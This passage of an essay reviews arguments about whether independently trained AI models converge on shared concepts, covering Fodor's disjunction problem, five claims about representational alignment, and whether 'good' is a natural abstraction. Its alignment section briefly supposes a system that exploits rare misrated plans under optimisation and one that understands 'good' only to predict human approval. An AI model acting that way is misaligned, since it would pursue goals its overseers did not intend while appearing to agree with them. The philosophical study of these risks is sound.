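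So robustness offers a way to test Stakenborg's claim, though it doesn't refute it. If she is right, agreement should weaken as researchers change the learners' senses, scale, purposes and data. Each time agreement survives such a change, shared conditions become a worse explanation for it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* suggests building simulated worlds whose true structure is known, then checking whether independently trained models recover it. Researchers would then know the right answer, although people would still have designed the worlds.

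### What are the models agreeing about?

The argument from convergence also depends on knowing which category the learners share. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that we can't identify it from similarity scores. They borrow a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in bad light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that it occurs by mistake when the person sees the horse. But the state correlates even better with "dog or badly lit horse" than with "dog", so correlation alone gives us no reason to call anything a mistake.

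Agreement between networks doesn't show which feature they are responding to. If every dog in the training pictures is standing on grass, two networks may group the pictures identically. Both might be responding to dogs, both to grass, or one to each, and a perfect similarity score on those pictures would fit all three cases. We could learn more by showing the networks a dog on snow, which would also test whether "dog" is the projectible category here.

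Landau and Keren favour theories on which a representation's content depends on its function. In Nicholas Shea's version, an internal state gets its content from how it helps a system succeed, and either learning or evolution can give it that function. Landau and Keren therefore sensibly recommend studying how the later parts of a network use a representation, instead of only comparing it with representations in other networks. Their suggestion that the corrections by Gröger and colleagues illustrate Fodor's problem is less convincing, because those corrections remove chance similarity, and Fodor's problem remains even when the correlation is perfect.

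They also accept a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which models are converging on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. They object to the further claim that the models are recovering the structure of reality itself.

Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp, who wrote *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five claims that are easy to run together:

- Different models' representations share a structure.
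- The amount of shared structure is growing.
- The shared structure is accurate.
- Its accuracy is growing.
- It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

They defend the first, reject the last and take no position on the others. One of their reasons is that models can agree about things that don't exist. "Dragon" has almost the same neighbours in English as "dragão" has in Portuguese, including the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons are similarly close to pictures of serpents. This agreement reflects something real, which is what people write and draw, but nobody concludes from it that dragons exist. To interpret it correctly, we would have to know already that they are fictional.

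They attribute the shared structure to human experience. Words like "mountain" and "trail" occur together, and mountains and trails appear together in photographs, because people come across them together. This is close to Stakenborg's view, but it still gives the world an important role, because where the mountains are doesn't depend on the people who see them.

The case against the fifth claim is persuasive, but most realists about kinds don't need that claim. Viscosity, for example, is not fundamental, but it doesn't depend on observers. If models agree about it, they could be right about something objective without having found the most fundamental level of reality.

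### Is "good" a concept that other learners would share?

These disputes matter for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. If capable systems think in roughly our categories, researchers can hope to find those categories inside a network and use them, and methods for interpreting one model should also work on the next. Some researchers hope for "alignment by default", in which a system forms a concept of human values as it learns to model people accurately, and engineers only have to make that concept the system's goal.

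Stakenborg thinks much of this may work for now because models trained on human data will probably go on having human-like concepts. That reason is less reassuring because it depends on how companies currently train models, which could change. She still wants researchers to study the insides of networks, but without assuming that their findings will apply to every capable system.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats the concept "good" as the most important case. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, learned a general concept of goodness in training, and perhaps a natural one. If so, leaving more decisions to AI systems would be safer, and retraining them to fit narrower human goals could make them worse. If the concept is convergent only under narrow conditions, it might match ours in nearly every ordinary case but differ under pressure. The paper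 leaves open which is true.

A small difference can matter a lot when a system searches for the best option. Suppose a machine rates plans as we do, except for 100 out of a million, which it rates above all the others. A test on randomly chosen plans would show 99.99 per cent agreement, but if the machine picks its highest-rated plan, it will always choose one of those 100. The author therefore worries about further reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results and so encourages it to find such plans.

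The commenter who defended universal pressures guessed that "good", as humans understand it, is not a natural abstraction. Another commenter traced the concept to our evolution as social primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, different human cultures would share the concept, but intelligent creatures that live socially like ants might not. Ramidi and Scharp add that many philosophers deny that moral terms describe the world at all, and that many of those who think they do also think morality depends on more basic facts.

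An AI system can still learn our concept of "good". A system that has to predict people needs some idea of what they call good, just as a biologist who studies ants needs to know how they recognise nestmates. The first commenter accepted that "good" might be a natural abstraction for this purpose. A third commenter pointed out, though, that having a concept is different from being motivated by it. People understand complete selfishness and complete altruism without living by either. A system could therefore understand "good" as well as any person does and use that understanding only to predict what people will approve of.
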